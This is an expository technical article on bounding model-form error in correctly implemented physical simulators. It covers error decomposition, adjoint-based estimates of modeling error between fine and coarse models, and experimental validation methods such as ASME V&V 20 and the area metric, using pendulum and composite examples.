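# Bounding model-form error in simulators that are correctly implemented but approximate

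## What is model-form error, and what would it mean to bound it?

A simulator predicts how a real system behaves by solving a mathematical model of it. Engineers use simulators to estimate the peak stress in a bridge or the lift on a wing, mostly because testing the real thing would be too expensive or would destroy it. The model always simplifies the system; it may leave out friction, treat steel as perfectly elastic, or use a rough formula for turbulence. Model-form error, which statisticians also call model discrepancy, is the error that these simplifications cause. It would remain even if the program had no bugs, computed with unlimited precision, and used the best possible value for every constant in its equations.

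Bounding model-form error means stating a limit it does not exceed and the conditions under which that limit holds. Mathematics is enough to bound the errors introduced in solving the equations on a computer. Model-form error is the discrepancy between the equations and the world, so any bound on it must depend on measurements of the world or assumptions about it.

### Four sources of error

Suppose a simulator predicts the period of a pendulum, a weight that swings from a pivot on a light rigid rod. The period is the time of one full swing there and back. The simulator assumes that gravity pulls the weight back towards the vertical with a force proportional to the angle φ between the rod and the vertical. Its equation of motion is φ″ = −(g/L)φ, where L is the length of the rod and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

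The predicted period can be wrong because of a bug, such as a plus typed for a minus. The program also moves time forward in small steps and rounds every number, so it only approximates the solution of its equation; this is numerical error. The user may have entered a length of 1.00 m for a rod that measures 1.02 m, which is a parameter error. Finally, the equation makes the restoring force proportional to φ, but the true force is proportional to sin φ. This is model-form error, and correcting the code, shortening the time step or measuring the rod more accurately will not reduce it.

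The usual way to write this down, which Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, takes as his starting point, is

y_true(x) = f(x, θ*) + δ(x).

Here x is the condition (for the pendulum, the amplitude, meaning the largest angle of the swing), y_true(x) is what really happens, θ* stands for the best parameter values, f(x, θ*) is the exact solution of the simulator's equations at those values, and δ(x) is the model-form error. A real program has neither the exact solution nor θ*. Write θ for the values that the user entered, f_h(x, θ) for the output of a bug-free program with time step h, and y_sim(x) for the output of the program at hand. Adding and subtracting the quantities in between gives

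y_true(x) − y_sim(x) = δ(x) + [f(x, θ*) − f(x, θ)] + [f(x, θ) − f_h(x, θ)] + [f_h(x, θ) − y_sim(x)].

From left to right, the terms on the right-hand side are model-form error, parameter error, numerical error and the effect of bugs. Smyl's version has only three terms because it assumes the code is correct. Each term can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. In a 2012 report on assessing simulators, a US National Academies committee warned that numerical error can hide whether a program gets the "right answer for the right reason".

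### Why data do not separate the parts

An experiment yields y_true(x) plus measurement noise. Subtracting the simulator's output from this measurement gives the sum of the four terms, but that sum alone doesn't determine the size of each term.

Suppose an engineer times the pendulum at an amplitude of 20° and finds a period 0.8% longer than the simulator predicts. She could attribute the difference to the force law, or she could enter a rod 1.5% longer than the real one. Because the period grows with the square root of the length, the longer rod would make the simulator match her measurement, but it would also make the simulator wrong for very small swings, where it had been right.

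O'Hagan (2015) pointed out in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that the ambiguity is general, because for any θ, setting δ(x) = y_true(x) − f(x, θ) reproduces reality perfectly. Unlimited data would reveal y_true across the tested range but would not determine θ. His example is a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator computes work as βx. The real machine loses some effort to friction and delivers 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), so the true rate at very low effort is 0.65. If an analyst ignores δ, more data increase confidence in a wrong value of β. With unlimited data, the fitted β is 0.605 from tests at efforts between 0.1 and 2, 0.565 from tests between 0.1 and 4, and 0.529 from tests between 2 and 6.

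For the same machine, δ depends on how the "best" parameters are defined. If θ* is the true physical rate, 0.65, the model-form error at x = 4 is −0.43. Another convention, which *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) traces to Tuo and Wu, defines θ* as the value that brings the simulator closest to reality in the least-squares sense. Over the range from 0.1 to 4, that value is 0.565, and the model-form error at x = 4 shrinks to −0.09. A bound on δ therefore requires a definition of θ*, but a bound on the total error does not, because shifting error from one term to another does not change the sum.

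The standard treatment, proposed by Kennedy and O'Hagan in 2001, treats δ as an unknown smooth function, gives it a prior probability distribution, and estimates it jointly with θ. This works well for predictions between tested conditions, but it does not settle how much of the mismatch with the data is due to θ and how much to δ. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) calls parameters and discrepancy "fundamentally confounded", and the prior for δ can continue to affect the parameter estimates however much data are collected. Measurement noise adds a further ambiguity, examined in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation* (2026), because a large discrepancy with little noise can fit a finite data set about as well as a small discrepancy with more noise. In *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian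 Calibration* (2026), van Beek, Dawson and colleagues found that measuring several outputs at once helps, since each output constrains the parameters in a different way. This improvement depends on the added assumption that one set of parameter values governs all the outputs.

### What a proof about the code covers

Verification checks that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation measures how far its predictions lie from experiments. Most verification consists of running the program on problems with known solutions, but the National Academies committee noted that no number of such tests proves a code free of errors. Formal verification can do so by replacing tests with mathematical proof, but that proof doesn't establish how closely the program's predictions match experiments.

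Kellison and Appel (2022), in *Verified Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations*, used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that a short C program solves an equation of motion to a stated accuracy. The equation is the small-angle pendulum's, in units where g/L = 1. Appel (2024) set out the chain of proofs on a poster. One proof establishes that the C program computes exactly what the algorithm prescribes in the computer's rounded arithmetic. Another bounds the rounding error, and a third bounds the error of advancing in finite steps. Adding the two bounds, by the triangle inequality, bounds the program's total error against the equation's exact solution. The chain ends at the mathematical specification, which here is the equation φ″ = −φ. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, had earlier built a proof that also runs from the equation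 to the printed numbers, for a program that computes waves in one dimension.

In the four-part sum, such a proof sets the bug term to zero and limits the numerical term. This helps because any remaining mismatch with an experiment must then come from the parameters, the model form or the measurement. But the proof does not involve δ. Even with every theorem holding, the verified program would give about a quarter of the true period for a real pendulum released from 179°.

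Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, made this argument about military software. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. A proof that the program matched its model would not have helped, since the designers had left the moon out of the model. Smith concluded that there was no theory of the relation between model and world. This goes too far for simulators of physical systems, because where we can measure the real output, we can use validation to estimate how well the model matches the world, though not to prove it.

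### The pendulum's error in numbers

The pendulum is a convenient case because its δ has an exact formula, provided that a frictionless pendulum on a rigid rod stands in for reality. The simulator's period is T₀ = 2π√(L/g), which does not contain the amplitude. The true period at amplitude α, as Denker (2025), in *Classical Simple Pendulum*, derives it, is

T(α) = T₀ / M(1, cos(α/2)),

where M is the arithmetic-geometric mean: replace two numbers by their average and by the square root of their product, and repeat until the two agree. For small swings the ratio T/T₀ is close to 1 + α²/16, with α in radians. For a rod of 1 m the simulator predicts 2.006 seconds at every amplitude, and the errors come out as follows.

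| Amplitude | True period ÷ simulated period | δ, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 0.004 |
| 20° | 1.008 | 0.015 |
| 45° | 1.040 | 0.080 |
| 90° | 1.18 | 0.36 |
| 170° | 2.44 | 2.89 |
| 179° | 3.90 | 5.82 |

The true period is longer because sin φ is smaller than φ, so the real pull towards the vertical is weaker than the simulated one. Near the top, gravity acts almost along the rod and the weight moves slowly. The period grows without limit as the amplitude approaches 180°, but the growth is slow. In Denker's figures, each tenfold reduction in the angle left before 180° adds about 1.47 times T₀.

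Someone who tested this simulator at every amplitude up to 20° would find only errors below 1%. A very careful tester might notice that the error grows with the square of the amplitude and extrapolate from that. At 179°, the extrapolation gives a factor of 1.61, while the true factor is 3.90.

### What a bound has to state

The claim "the simulator is accurate to 1%" therefore can't be checked yet. One thing it lacks is a quantity of interest, the single output on which a decision depends. The National Academies committee held that statements about error are well founded only for a specified quantity. In its example, a model may predict a structural component's average stress much better than its maximum stress. For the pendulum at 45°, the simulated period is off by only 4%, but if the quantity of interest is the weight's position at a given moment, the timing errors add up with each swing.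 *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018) calculates that the simulator and pendulum are half a period apart after about 13 swings. Even at 20°, where the period is accurate to within 1%, this happens after about 65 swings.

The claim must also specify the set of states it covers. Villarino (2012), in *The AGM Simple Pendulum*, quotes a result that does this. For every amplitude α from 0° to 90°, the ratio of true to simulated period lies between (α/2)/sin(α/2) and √(α/sin α). At 90° the limits are 1.11 and 1.25, and the true ratio is 1.18. Villarino complained that hardly any of the many published approximations to the pendulum's period come with proved limits. More often, an author reports the largest error found. Chachiyo (2025), in *Simple and accurate nonlinear pendulum motion for the full range of amplitudes*, gives a better formula for the period and reports a maximum error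 of 0.17%, based on nearly 800 closely spaced amplitudes. That check is convincing for such a smooth function, but a grid that fine is impossible for a simulator with dozens of inputs.

A bound can also be either average-case or uniform. An average-case bound limits the error under a stated distribution P of conditions. Either the mean of |δ(x)| under P is at most ε, or |δ(x)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − p for x drawn from P. A uniform bound limits the error at every condition in a stated set S, so |δ(x)| ≤ ε for all x in S. A uniform bound on S implies an average-case bound for every distribution on S. The converse is false, as the pendulum shows. If every amplitude between 0° and 180° is equally likely, the true period is on average 1.39 times the simulated one, and in 17 cases out of 18 it is at most 2.44 times as long. Both statements are correct average-case bounds. There is no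 uniform bound on this set, because the error in seconds grows without limit as the amplitude approaches 180°.

Measuring the error as a share of the true period gives a uniform bound, since the error then stays below 100% at every amplitude. But that bound is too loose to be useful, which is the usual problem with worst-case bounds. The National Academies committee judged that they are often too conservative to be informative, but powerful when they are informative.

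"With probability 90%" is also ambiguous about whether failures are independent or shared, which the committee illustrated with weapons. If a factory makes one dud in ten, each weapon has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the rest. If instead there is a 10% chance that the science behind the design is wrong, each weapon still has a 10% chance of failing, but either all of them work or none does. Model-form error tends to be of the second kind. Every run and every copy of a simulator is missing the same physics, so averaging over more of them does not remove the error.

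### Where the tests were and where the predictions go

A simulator's validation domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared it with experiments. Its application domain is the range in which people will use its predictions. In another of the committee's examples, experimenters drop a bowling ball from heights of 10 to 60 m, because their tower is no taller, and want to predict its fall from 100 m. That height is in the application domain but outside the validation domain. Their model ignores air resistance, which hardly matters for a bowling ball at the speeds they tested. Ignoring it contributes to δ at 100 m, but they have no measurement at that height from which to estimate how much.

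For the pendulum tested up to 20°, the 1% bound is sound as long as the application domain also ends at 20°. Whether it does depends on who or what chooses the amplitude. An optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for the inputs or behavior that score best in the simulator, chooses states by their simulated score, regardless of how often testers visited them. It can therefore leave the validation domain, or settle on rare states where the simulator is badly wrong even though an average-case bound holds. A uniform bound holds during such a search, but only while the search stays inside the set for which the bound was proved.

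## Can the error be computed by comparing the simulator with a finer model?

Engineers often have a better model than the one they run. For example, they can write down the equations for a block of epoxy with every glass bead in place, but solving them may take too much computing time for the job, so they solve the equations for a uniform block with averaged stiffness instead. They can still estimate how far the simple model's answer is from the detailed model's answer without solving the detailed model.

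This is possible because checking a solution usually takes much less computation than finding one. The engineer solves the simple model and puts its solution into the detailed model's equations. The amount by which the equations fail to balance is called the residual, and if it is zero, the two models agree. Otherwise, the engineer must work out how the residual affects the quantity of interest. Oden and Prudhomme (2002) set out a general theory for doing so in *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics*. They call the detailed model the fine model and the simple one the coarse model. By "modeling error" they mean the difference between the two models' answers, whereas model-form error is a difference from reality.

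### A residual and its weight

In a variant of the pendulum example, a motor at the pivot holds the rod still at an angle φ. The fine model balances the motor against gravity with the equation sin φ = τ, where τ is the motor's torque divided by the torque that gravity exerts on a horizontal rod. The coarse model replaces sin φ with φ, giving φ = τ. The quantity of interest is the angle φ.

For τ = 0.5 the coarse answer is 0.5 radians, or 28.6°. At that angle, gravity in the fine model supplies a torque of sin 0.5 = 0.4794, which leaves a residual of 0.0206. Near 0.5 radians, gravity's torque grows by cos 0.5 = 0.878 per radian, so the rod has to swing out about 0.0206/0.878 = 0.0234 radians, or 1.34°, further before the torques balance. The fine model's actual answer is 30°, which is 1.35° above the coarse one.

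The factor 1/0.878 is a single-number version of the adjoint solution, or influence function, which converts an imbalance in the equations into a change in the quantity of interest. In a simulator of a structure or a flow, the residual has a value at every point, and the adjoint solution gives a weight for each one. If the engineer wants to know the stress in a bolt, an unbalanced force next to the bolt gets a large weight, while the same force at the far end of the beam may get almost none. Finding the weights requires solving one more set of equations, the adjoint problem, which is linear even when the model is not, and this limits the extra computation.

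Numerical analysts developed this weighting for numerical error, where the "coarse" solution comes from the same equations on a coarser mesh. Endtmayer, Langer and colleagues (2024), in *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity*, trace the automated procedure, known as the dual-weighted residual method, to Becker and Rannacher. Oden and Prudhomme generalized it to cases where the coarse and fine solutions come from different equations. Braack and Ern (2003), in *A posteriori control of modeling errors and discretization errors*, also applied the method to model error and added a procedure that refines the model and the mesh together so that neither error dominates.

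### The error representation

Write the fine model as

B(u; v) = F(v) for every v.

Here u is the full state of the system, such as the displacement at every point of a structure. F represents the loads, B represents the system's response to them, and v is a test function, which picks out a place, or a weighted combination of places, where load and response have to balance. Q(u) is the quantity of interest. The influence function p solves

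B′(u; v, p) = Q′(u; v) for every v,

where the prime means the derivative with respect to u. The coarse model has a simpler B and yields a coarse state u₀ and a coarse influence function p₀. Their errors relative to the fine model are e₀ = u − u₀ and ε₀ = p − p₀. Two residuals measure how badly the coarse pair fails the fine equations:

R(u₀; v) = F(v) − B(u₀; v), and R̄(u₀, p₀; v) = Q′(u₀; v) − B′(u₀; v, p₀).

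Theorem 1 of Oden and Prudhomme then gives the difference between the models exactly:

Q(u) − Q(u₀) = R(u₀; p₀) + ½[R(u₀; ε₀) + R̄(u₀, p₀; e₀)] + r(e₀, ε₀).

The term R(u₀; p₀) is the coarse solution's residual, weighted by the coarse influence function. Anyone who has solved the coarse model and its adjoint can compute it. For the pendulum at τ = 0.5, the coarse weight is 1, so this term is 0.0206, or 87% of the difference.

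The bracket corrects for slight errors in the coarse weights. It contains e₀ and ε₀, which are unknown without solving the fine model, so they have to be estimated or bounded by a method that depends on the application. They are often estimated by solving linear equations. For the pendulum, this changes the weight from 1 to 1/0.878 and brings the estimate to 99% of the difference.

The remainder r is a sum of terms that each multiply three errors together, along with second and third derivatives of B and Q. Oden and Prudhomme drop it when they have reason to think the errors are small. They also give a shorter formula, R(u₀; p₀) + R(u₀; ε₀), which drops terms quadratic in the errors as well. They warn that the longer formula may not be more accurate than the shorter one, because it relies on more quantities that have to be guessed.

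### Elastic composites: bounds with nothing dropped

In a linear problem the second derivatives of B vanish, and if Q is linear as well, r is exactly zero. Elastic composites are of this kind. The fine model has a stiffness E(x) that jumps between glass and epoxy from point to point, and the coarse model has an averaged stiffness E₀. The theorem shrinks to

Q(u) − Q(u₀) = R(u₀; p₀) + B(e₀, ε₀).

Only the last term is unknown, but it can be bounded using the energy norm ‖v‖ = √B(v, v), which for an elastic body measures the strain energy in a displacement v. At every point, the strains of the coarse solution give one stress with the true stiffness and another with the averaged stiffness. The difference between these stresses, (E − E₀)∇u₀, involves only known quantities, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖e₀‖ cannot exceed the energy norm of the strain that this difference would produce.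 The same argument bounds ‖ε₀‖.

Multiplying the two limits would already bound B(e₀, ε₀), though loosely. Oden and Prudhomme use the identity

B(e₀, ε₀) = ¼‖s e₀ + ε₀/s‖² − ¼‖s e₀ − ε₀/s‖²,

in which s is a scaling factor of their choice, and bound each square from above and from below. The result is a pair of computable numbers that enclose Q(u) − Q(u₀). These are true bounds, provided that the coarse solutions are accurate and the stiffness of the fine model is known everywhere. The estimates are also close. Over a large number of two- and three-dimensional examples, the estimated difference was typically 1.0 to 1.1 times the actual one, where a good fine solution existed for comparison.

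Their worked example is a specimen with a single layer of glass beads, about 0.8 mm across, in epoxy under compression. The quantity of interest is one component of stress, averaged over a single bead. The procedure starts from the uniform block, restores the real microstructure in a small region around the bead, and solves again in that region, using the coarse solution for the conditions at its edge. If the estimated error is still above the tolerance, the procedure enlarges the region. Over three successively larger regions, the modeling error fell from 17.0% to 9.05% to 2.1%, although most of the specimen remained a uniform block.

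Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues (2006), in *Multiscale Modeling of Physical Phenomena*, turned this into a family of algorithms for choosing among a whole hierarchy of models. If u₁ comes from a slightly simplified model, u₂ from a simpler one and so on down to u_N, the total difference is a sum of steps:

Q(u) − Q(u_N) = [Q(u) − Q(u₁)] + [Q(u₁) − Q(u₂)] + … + [Q(u_N₋₁) − Q(u_N)].

The algorithms estimate the error and refine the model where it matters, so the model that meets the tolerance may have fine detail in some places and averages elsewhere.

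When B and Q are linear, Q(u) = F(p), and the influence function p does not depend on the loads, so it can be computed once and used for every load. Vella and Prudhomme (2026), in *Accelerated estimation of quantities of interest via adjoint-based model reduction*, build a reduced-order approximation of the adjoint solution alone and use it across many load cases. *Certification of PGD reduced-order models with separated spatial variables* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in a quantity of interest for another kind of reduced-order approximation, again using an adjoint and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for a symmetric linear problem.

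### Fluid flow: estimates that drop terms

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a viscous fluid. The Stokes equations omit the convective term (u·∇)u, which represents the fluid's inertia, and are therefore linear. The omission causes little error when the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, is low. Oden and Prudhomme took Navier–Stokes as the fine model, Stokes as the coarse model and the total kinetic energy of the flow as the quantity of interest. The residual is then the omitted term, evaluated on the Stokes flow.

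Here r does not vanish, because the convective term multiplies the velocity by itself. To get an answer, they drop the quadratic and cubic terms in the errors. They also neglect a convective term next to a viscous one to limit the error in the influence function. They present the results as upper and lower bounds on the modeling error, in the same notation as for the composite, but these bounds enclose an approximation to the difference, so the difference itself can lie outside them. They offer the case as an illustration of the theory and give no numerical results. They note that the Navier–Stokes equations are easy enough to solve directly at such low speeds.

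Cnossen (2007), in *Goal-oriented modelling-error estimation for hierarchical models of a different type*, tested a related case. His fine model was the viscous Burgers equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for fluid flow, and his coarse model left out the viscosity. In one test, the estimate weighted by the fine model's influence function was 1.46 times the actual difference. Restoring two of the largest dropped terms reduced the ratio to 1.12, but he could evaluate them only because he had also solved the fine model. With the coarse influence function, the only one that can be computed quickly enough to be useful, the ratio was 1.38 without the extra terms and 0.77 with them. He concluded that 1.38 looked better than 1.46 only because errors happened to cancel.

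He also timed the method. Solving the coarse model and its adjoint, then evaluating the estimate, took 234.9 seconds in total, while solving the fine model took 177.6. For this problem, he judged that switching between models to save time was "a waste of time". The method saves time only when the fine model takes much longer to solve than the coarse one, and in those cases the estimate is also hard to check.

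*A posteriori analysis for dynamic model adaptation in convection dominated problems* (2016) illustrates that difficulty. The paper starts with the Euler equations, which omit viscosity and take less computation to solve, and switches to the Navier–Stokes equations wherever an indicator of model error is large. In one test, the combined model differed from the full Navier–Stokes model by about 15%. The paper does not compute this difference for the harder tests, flow over a step and around an airfoil.

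### Why the estimate weakens in extreme states

The dropped terms are products of errors, so they are negligible when the coarse model is nearly right and grow quickly as it gets worse. The table shows this for the motorized pendulum. Its last column is the residual τ − sin τ divided by cos τ, as in the calculation above.

| Torque τ | Coarse angle | Fine angle | Actual difference | Estimated difference |
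|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5° | 11.5° | 0.08° | 0.08° |
| 0.5 | 28.6° | 30.0° | 1.35° | 1.34° |
| 0.9 | 51.6° | 64.2° | 12.6° | 10.8° |
| 1.0 | 57.3° | 90.0° | 32.7° | 16.8° |
| 1.2 | 68.8° | none | none | 42.4° |

At τ = 1.0 the estimate is only half the difference. At τ = 1.2 gravity cannot balance the motor at any angle, so the rod goes over the top and keeps turning. The coarse model still predicts a resting position at 69°, and the estimated correction moves it to 111°.

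Oden and Prudhomme (2011), in *Control of modeling error in calibration and validation processes*, acknowledge that neglecting the remainder is legitimate only if the coarse solution is close to the fine one "in some sense". Someone has to check this again for each fine model, by calculation or by trying different coarse solutions. *Automated goal-oriented error control I*, a 2012 paper about numerical error, reported that computed estimates are typically too small in nonlinear problems, and called the proper treatment of the dropped terms an open question.

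A large estimate, such as a correction of 17° to an angle of 57°, gives an engineer good reason to distrust both the correction and the angle. A small estimate doesn't show that the error is small, because the linear part of an error can be zero when the rest is not. *Linearization Errors in Discrete Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Granzow, Seidl and Bond, 2023) gives a simple example. The function f(x) = x² has zero slope at 0, so a linear estimate of f(a) − f(0) is zero for every a.

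Granzow, Bond and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates* that this happens for a whole class of quantities, including the total energy in many standard problems. In their numerical example, the true value was about 670 and the actual error was 45.9, but the estimated error was zero to within the solver's precision. Their proof concerns numerical error and relies on a property of finite-element solutions that a coarse physical model may not have. But the estimate misses the same kind of second-order term that Oden and Prudhomme drop in their shorter formula, and their theorem does not rule out a similar failure.

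The 2023 paper by Granzow and colleagues derives an estimate that keeps the dropped terms, but evaluating it requires the fine solution, and an engineer who has that solution can find the difference by subtraction. The formula is still useful for deciding where to refine a mesh, which is what they intended it for. More recent work on fluids has not changed the position for model error. *Goal-Oriented Space-Time Adaptivity for the Navier-Stokes Equations* (Bruchhäuser, Margenberg and Bause, 2026) applies dual-weighted residuals to the full nonlinear equations, but uses them to control the errors of the mesh and the time step.

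An estimate of this kind also applies only to the condition at which it was computed, so it is neither an average-case bound nor a uniform one. In a nonlinear problem, the influence function changes with the state, so a search that visits a thousand states needs a thousand estimates, and those at the most unusual states are the least trustworthy.

### The fine model's own distance from reality

Suppose that none of this is a problem, and the engineer has a true bound on the difference between the models, as for the composite. The triangle inequality relates it to what she wants to know:

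|y_true − Q(u₀)| ≤ |y_true − Q(u)| + |Q(u) − Q(u₀)|.

The method bounds the last term. The term before it is the fine model's distance from reality, which computing with the two models cannot bound. Oden and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006, writing that one can estimate modeling error "provided one accepts the existence of a base model", their later name for the fine model. In 2011 Oden and Prudhomme described their earlier estimates as relative and added that the base model "itself may be in error with reality".

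The glass-bead example shows how much error the unbounded term can contain. Both models of the specimen treat stress as proportional to strain and assume that the beads stay attached to the epoxy, so doubling the load doubles every predicted stress in both. A modeling error of 2.1% therefore stays at 2.1% at every load, including loads at which real epoxy would crack and real beads would come loose. The bound remains valid for the difference between the two models, but it becomes less informative about the specimen as the load increases.

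Other ways of comparing models have the same limitation. A popular statistical method is to run the fine model at a few conditions and fit f_H(x) = ρ f_L(x) + δ_mf(x), where f_H is the fine model's output, f_L is the coarse model's, ρ is a constant and δ_mf is a smooth correction. Smyl points out that this correction describes a discrepancy between two models, not between a model and reality. The method also works poorly when the two models behave qualitatively differently, as the two pendulum models do above τ = 1.

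Engineers can add estimates for the remaining errors, as Oden, Babuška and colleagues (2005) did for the mesh and for uncertain material constants in *Theory and methodology for estimation and control of errors*. In their example, a block of aluminum fixed at one end, varying the constants by 1% and 8% changed two average displacements by less than 2%. It changed a third, much smaller one by 7%, even when the constants were uniform throughout the block. The sum of the estimates accounts more fully for the difference between the computed answer and the fine model's answer, but it doesn't include the fine model's own error.

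An extra assumption would carry the bound the rest of the way. Numerical analysts who compare a coarse mesh with a finer one face the same difficulty, since the finer mesh is not exact either. They commonly assume "saturation", which means that the finer result has at most a fixed fraction b of the coarser result's error, with b below 1. Applied to models, the assumption reads |y_true − Q(u)| ≤ b |y_true − Q(u₀)|, and substituting it into the triangle inequality gives

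|y_true − Q(u₀)| ≤ |Q(u) − Q(u₀)| / (1 − b).

If the fine model is always at least twice as accurate as the coarse one, b is 0.5 and the total error is at most twice the difference between the models. With b = 0.9, it is at most ten times the difference. For meshes, Granzow and colleagues note that mathematicians have proved saturation in some settings and found counterexamples in others, and that they know of no general way to verify it for nonlinear quantities. For physical models, b has to come from experiments that test the fine model, and it may be different under the conditions of use. Once the epoxy cracks, both models are wrong for the same reason and by nearly the same amount, so b is close to 1 and the bound is too large to be useful.

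## How do experiments measure the gap between a simulator and reality?

Only measurement can show how far a simulator is from reality, because comparing two models doesn't show how far off the better one is. Measuring the gap is easy when the predicted quantity is observed every day. The National Academies committee gives the example of forecasts of the next day's highest temperature in Norman, Oklahoma. On 90% of days, the actual high was within 6°F of the forecast by the US National Weather Service, which relies on simulation. A forecaster who repeated the current day's high would have needed a margin of 14°F to be right as often.

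Engineers usually have far fewer comparisons and must support a claim about a whole design with a handful of experiments. The claims they can support depend on how they choose those experiments and how they calculate the difference between the simulated and measured results.

### From single processes to the whole system

A validation campaign is a planned series of such experiments. Engineers first fix the quantity of interest, the accuracy that the decision requires and the application domain, then arrange the tests in a hierarchy. For the heat shield of a space capsule, the lowest level isolates single processes, such as the conduction of heat through a sample of the material. The next level combines a few processes, for instance by blowing hot gas over a sample until it chars. The level above tests a whole section of the shield, and the top level is a flight. Higher-level tests are more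 realistic, but engineers run fewer of them and can control and measure less in each.

A validation campaign needs lower-level tests, which isolate individual processes, because errors can cancel in the full system. Suppose the simulator overestimates the heat reaching the shield by 10% and underestimates the fraction that gets through by 10%. The heat reaching the cabin is then wrong by only 1%, and a flight test would show excellent agreement unless its conditions changed one error and not the other. Tests of the separate processes would reveal both errors, though they would miss any mistake in how the processes affect each other. If analysts can't test the full system, they can weight each lower-level test by how strongly the final prediction depends on the process it isolates. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (Paquette-Rufiange, Prudhomme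 and Laforest, 2023) reviews several ways of doing this.

For each test, the engineers measure the simulator's inputs, such as dimensions, masses and material constants, on the actual specimen, because they could adjust any unmeasured input until the output fits. Adjusting inputs to fit data is calibration. *Validation of imprecise probability models* (Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg) distinguishes calibration, which tries to correct a model, from validation, which only measures how correct it is. Careful engineers therefore keep some experiments out of the calibration. They simulate these, preferably before anyone has seen the results, and compare the simulator's output with the measurements.

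### One prediction against one measurement

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standardized how to compare simulations of fluid flow and heat transfer with experiments in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20. The method came out of a US Navy research program in the late 1990s, which tested ship models in three towing tanks to find out whether new flow simulators were good enough for designing vessels. Coleman, who chaired the committee that wrote the standard, explains the reasoning behind it in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*.

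Let S be the simulated value and D the measured one. The comparison error is E = S − D. Leaving bugs aside, it is the earlier sum of model-form error, parameter error (here δ_input) and numerical error with the signs reversed, less the error of the measurement:

E = δ_model + δ_input + δ_num − δ_D.

The signs are reversed because the standard subtracts reality from the simulation. Nobody knows δ_input, δ_num or δ_D, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be. They express this as a standard uncertainty u, an estimate of the error's standard deviation, and combine the three:

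u_val = √(u_D² + u_num² + u_input²).

For several independent inputs X_i, u_input² is the sum of (∂S/∂X_i)² u_i², where u_i is the uncertainty of X_i. The model-form error lies within E ± k·u_val, where k = 2 gives about 95% confidence if the errors are roughly normal.

For the pendulum with a 1 m rod, swinging at 20°, the simulator gives a period of 2.006 seconds and an electronic timer gives 2.021, so E is −0.015 seconds. If the timer's uncertainty is 0.003 seconds, the numerical uncertainty is 0.0005, and a 2 mm uncertainty in the rod's length contributes another 0.002, then u_val is 0.0036 seconds and the model-form error lies between −0.022 and −0.008. The simulator's period is therefore too short, by roughly 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. With a hand-held stopwatch that has an uncertainty of 0.05 seconds, the same reading would give an interval from about −0.12 to +0.09, which includes zero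 error as well as errors several times larger than the actual one.

Coleman's two rules of interpretation follow from this. When E is much larger than u_val, E is a good estimate of the model-form error. When E is no larger than u_val, the model-form error is probably no larger than the other errors combined, and it would take a better experiment to show that a better simulator was an improvement. Agreement within the uncertainty is therefore weak evidence that the simulator is accurate if the uncertainty is large. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2020), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates an error and does not pass or fail a model.

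One experiment is enough to produce such an interval, but the interval holds only for the condition of that experiment. u_val can leave out uncertainty about that condition, because its u_input term uses the simulator's own derivatives. The simulated period does not depend on the amplitude, so an engineer who does not know whether the pendulum swung at 20° or 30° adds nothing to u_val. Her interval for the error is still right, but she does not know which amplitude it applies to.

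The 2009 edition of V&V 20, which ASME reaffirmed in 2021, is still current. ASME (2026) also lists a 2019 edition of the counterpart for solid mechanics and a 2024 supplement, VVUQ 20.1, for combining many comparisons into one measure. The supplement accounts for uncertainties that several measurements share. Ten small values of E are much weaker evidence if all ten readings came from the same badly calibrated sensor than if they came from independent sensors.

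### A distribution against a distribution

Steel bars from one batch do not all break at the same load. A simulator of such a system predicts a probability distribution, and the engineer has to compare it with a set of different measurements. Let F(y) be the predicted probability that the quantity is at most y, and S_n(y) the fraction of the n measurements that are at most y. Plotted against y, both curves climb from 0 to 1, F smoothly and S_n in steps. The area validation metric is the area between them:

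d(F, S_n) = ∫ |F(y) − S_n(y)| dy.

The area has the same units as the predicted quantity. If the prediction and the measurement are both single numbers, the area is the difference between them. In an example by Ferson and colleagues, the prediction is close to normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.2. A single measurement of 4 gives an area of 2, while eight measurements scattered between about 2.2 and 3.2 give an area of almost 0.6.

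With few measurements, the area is hard to interpret because it is positive even for a perfect simulator. If the predicted distribution is normal with standard deviation σ and exactly right, the area averages 1.13σ with one measurement, about 0.60σ with four, and 0.13σ with a hundred. An engineer who has broken four bars and found an area of 0.6σ cannot tell whether the simulator is right or slightly wrong.

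More data remove that difficulty but leave others. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that is half a year out of phase. It predicts summer heat in winter, but its distribution of temperatures over the year is perfect, so the area is zero. Rare large errors also add little to the area. If a simulator is exact for 99 bars in 100 and predicts a breaking load 50 kN too high for the other, the area is only 0.5 kN. That small area correctly suggests that the average error is small, but it doesn't help someone who needs the probability of a collapse.

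Paquette-Rufiange and colleagues repeat another objection, from Mullins and others, that worse data can make a model look better. Suppose every real bar breaks at exactly 100 kN, while uncertain inputs spread the simulator's predictions around 100 kN with a standard deviation of 5 kN. Many accurate measurements would give an area of 4 kN. If the instrument adds random errors with the same standard deviation, the two curves coincide and the area falls to zero. V&V 20 avoids this because a noisy instrument widens its interval. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises*, question the metric even where experimental and numerical errors are negligible, because the shapes of the two distributions affect the result.

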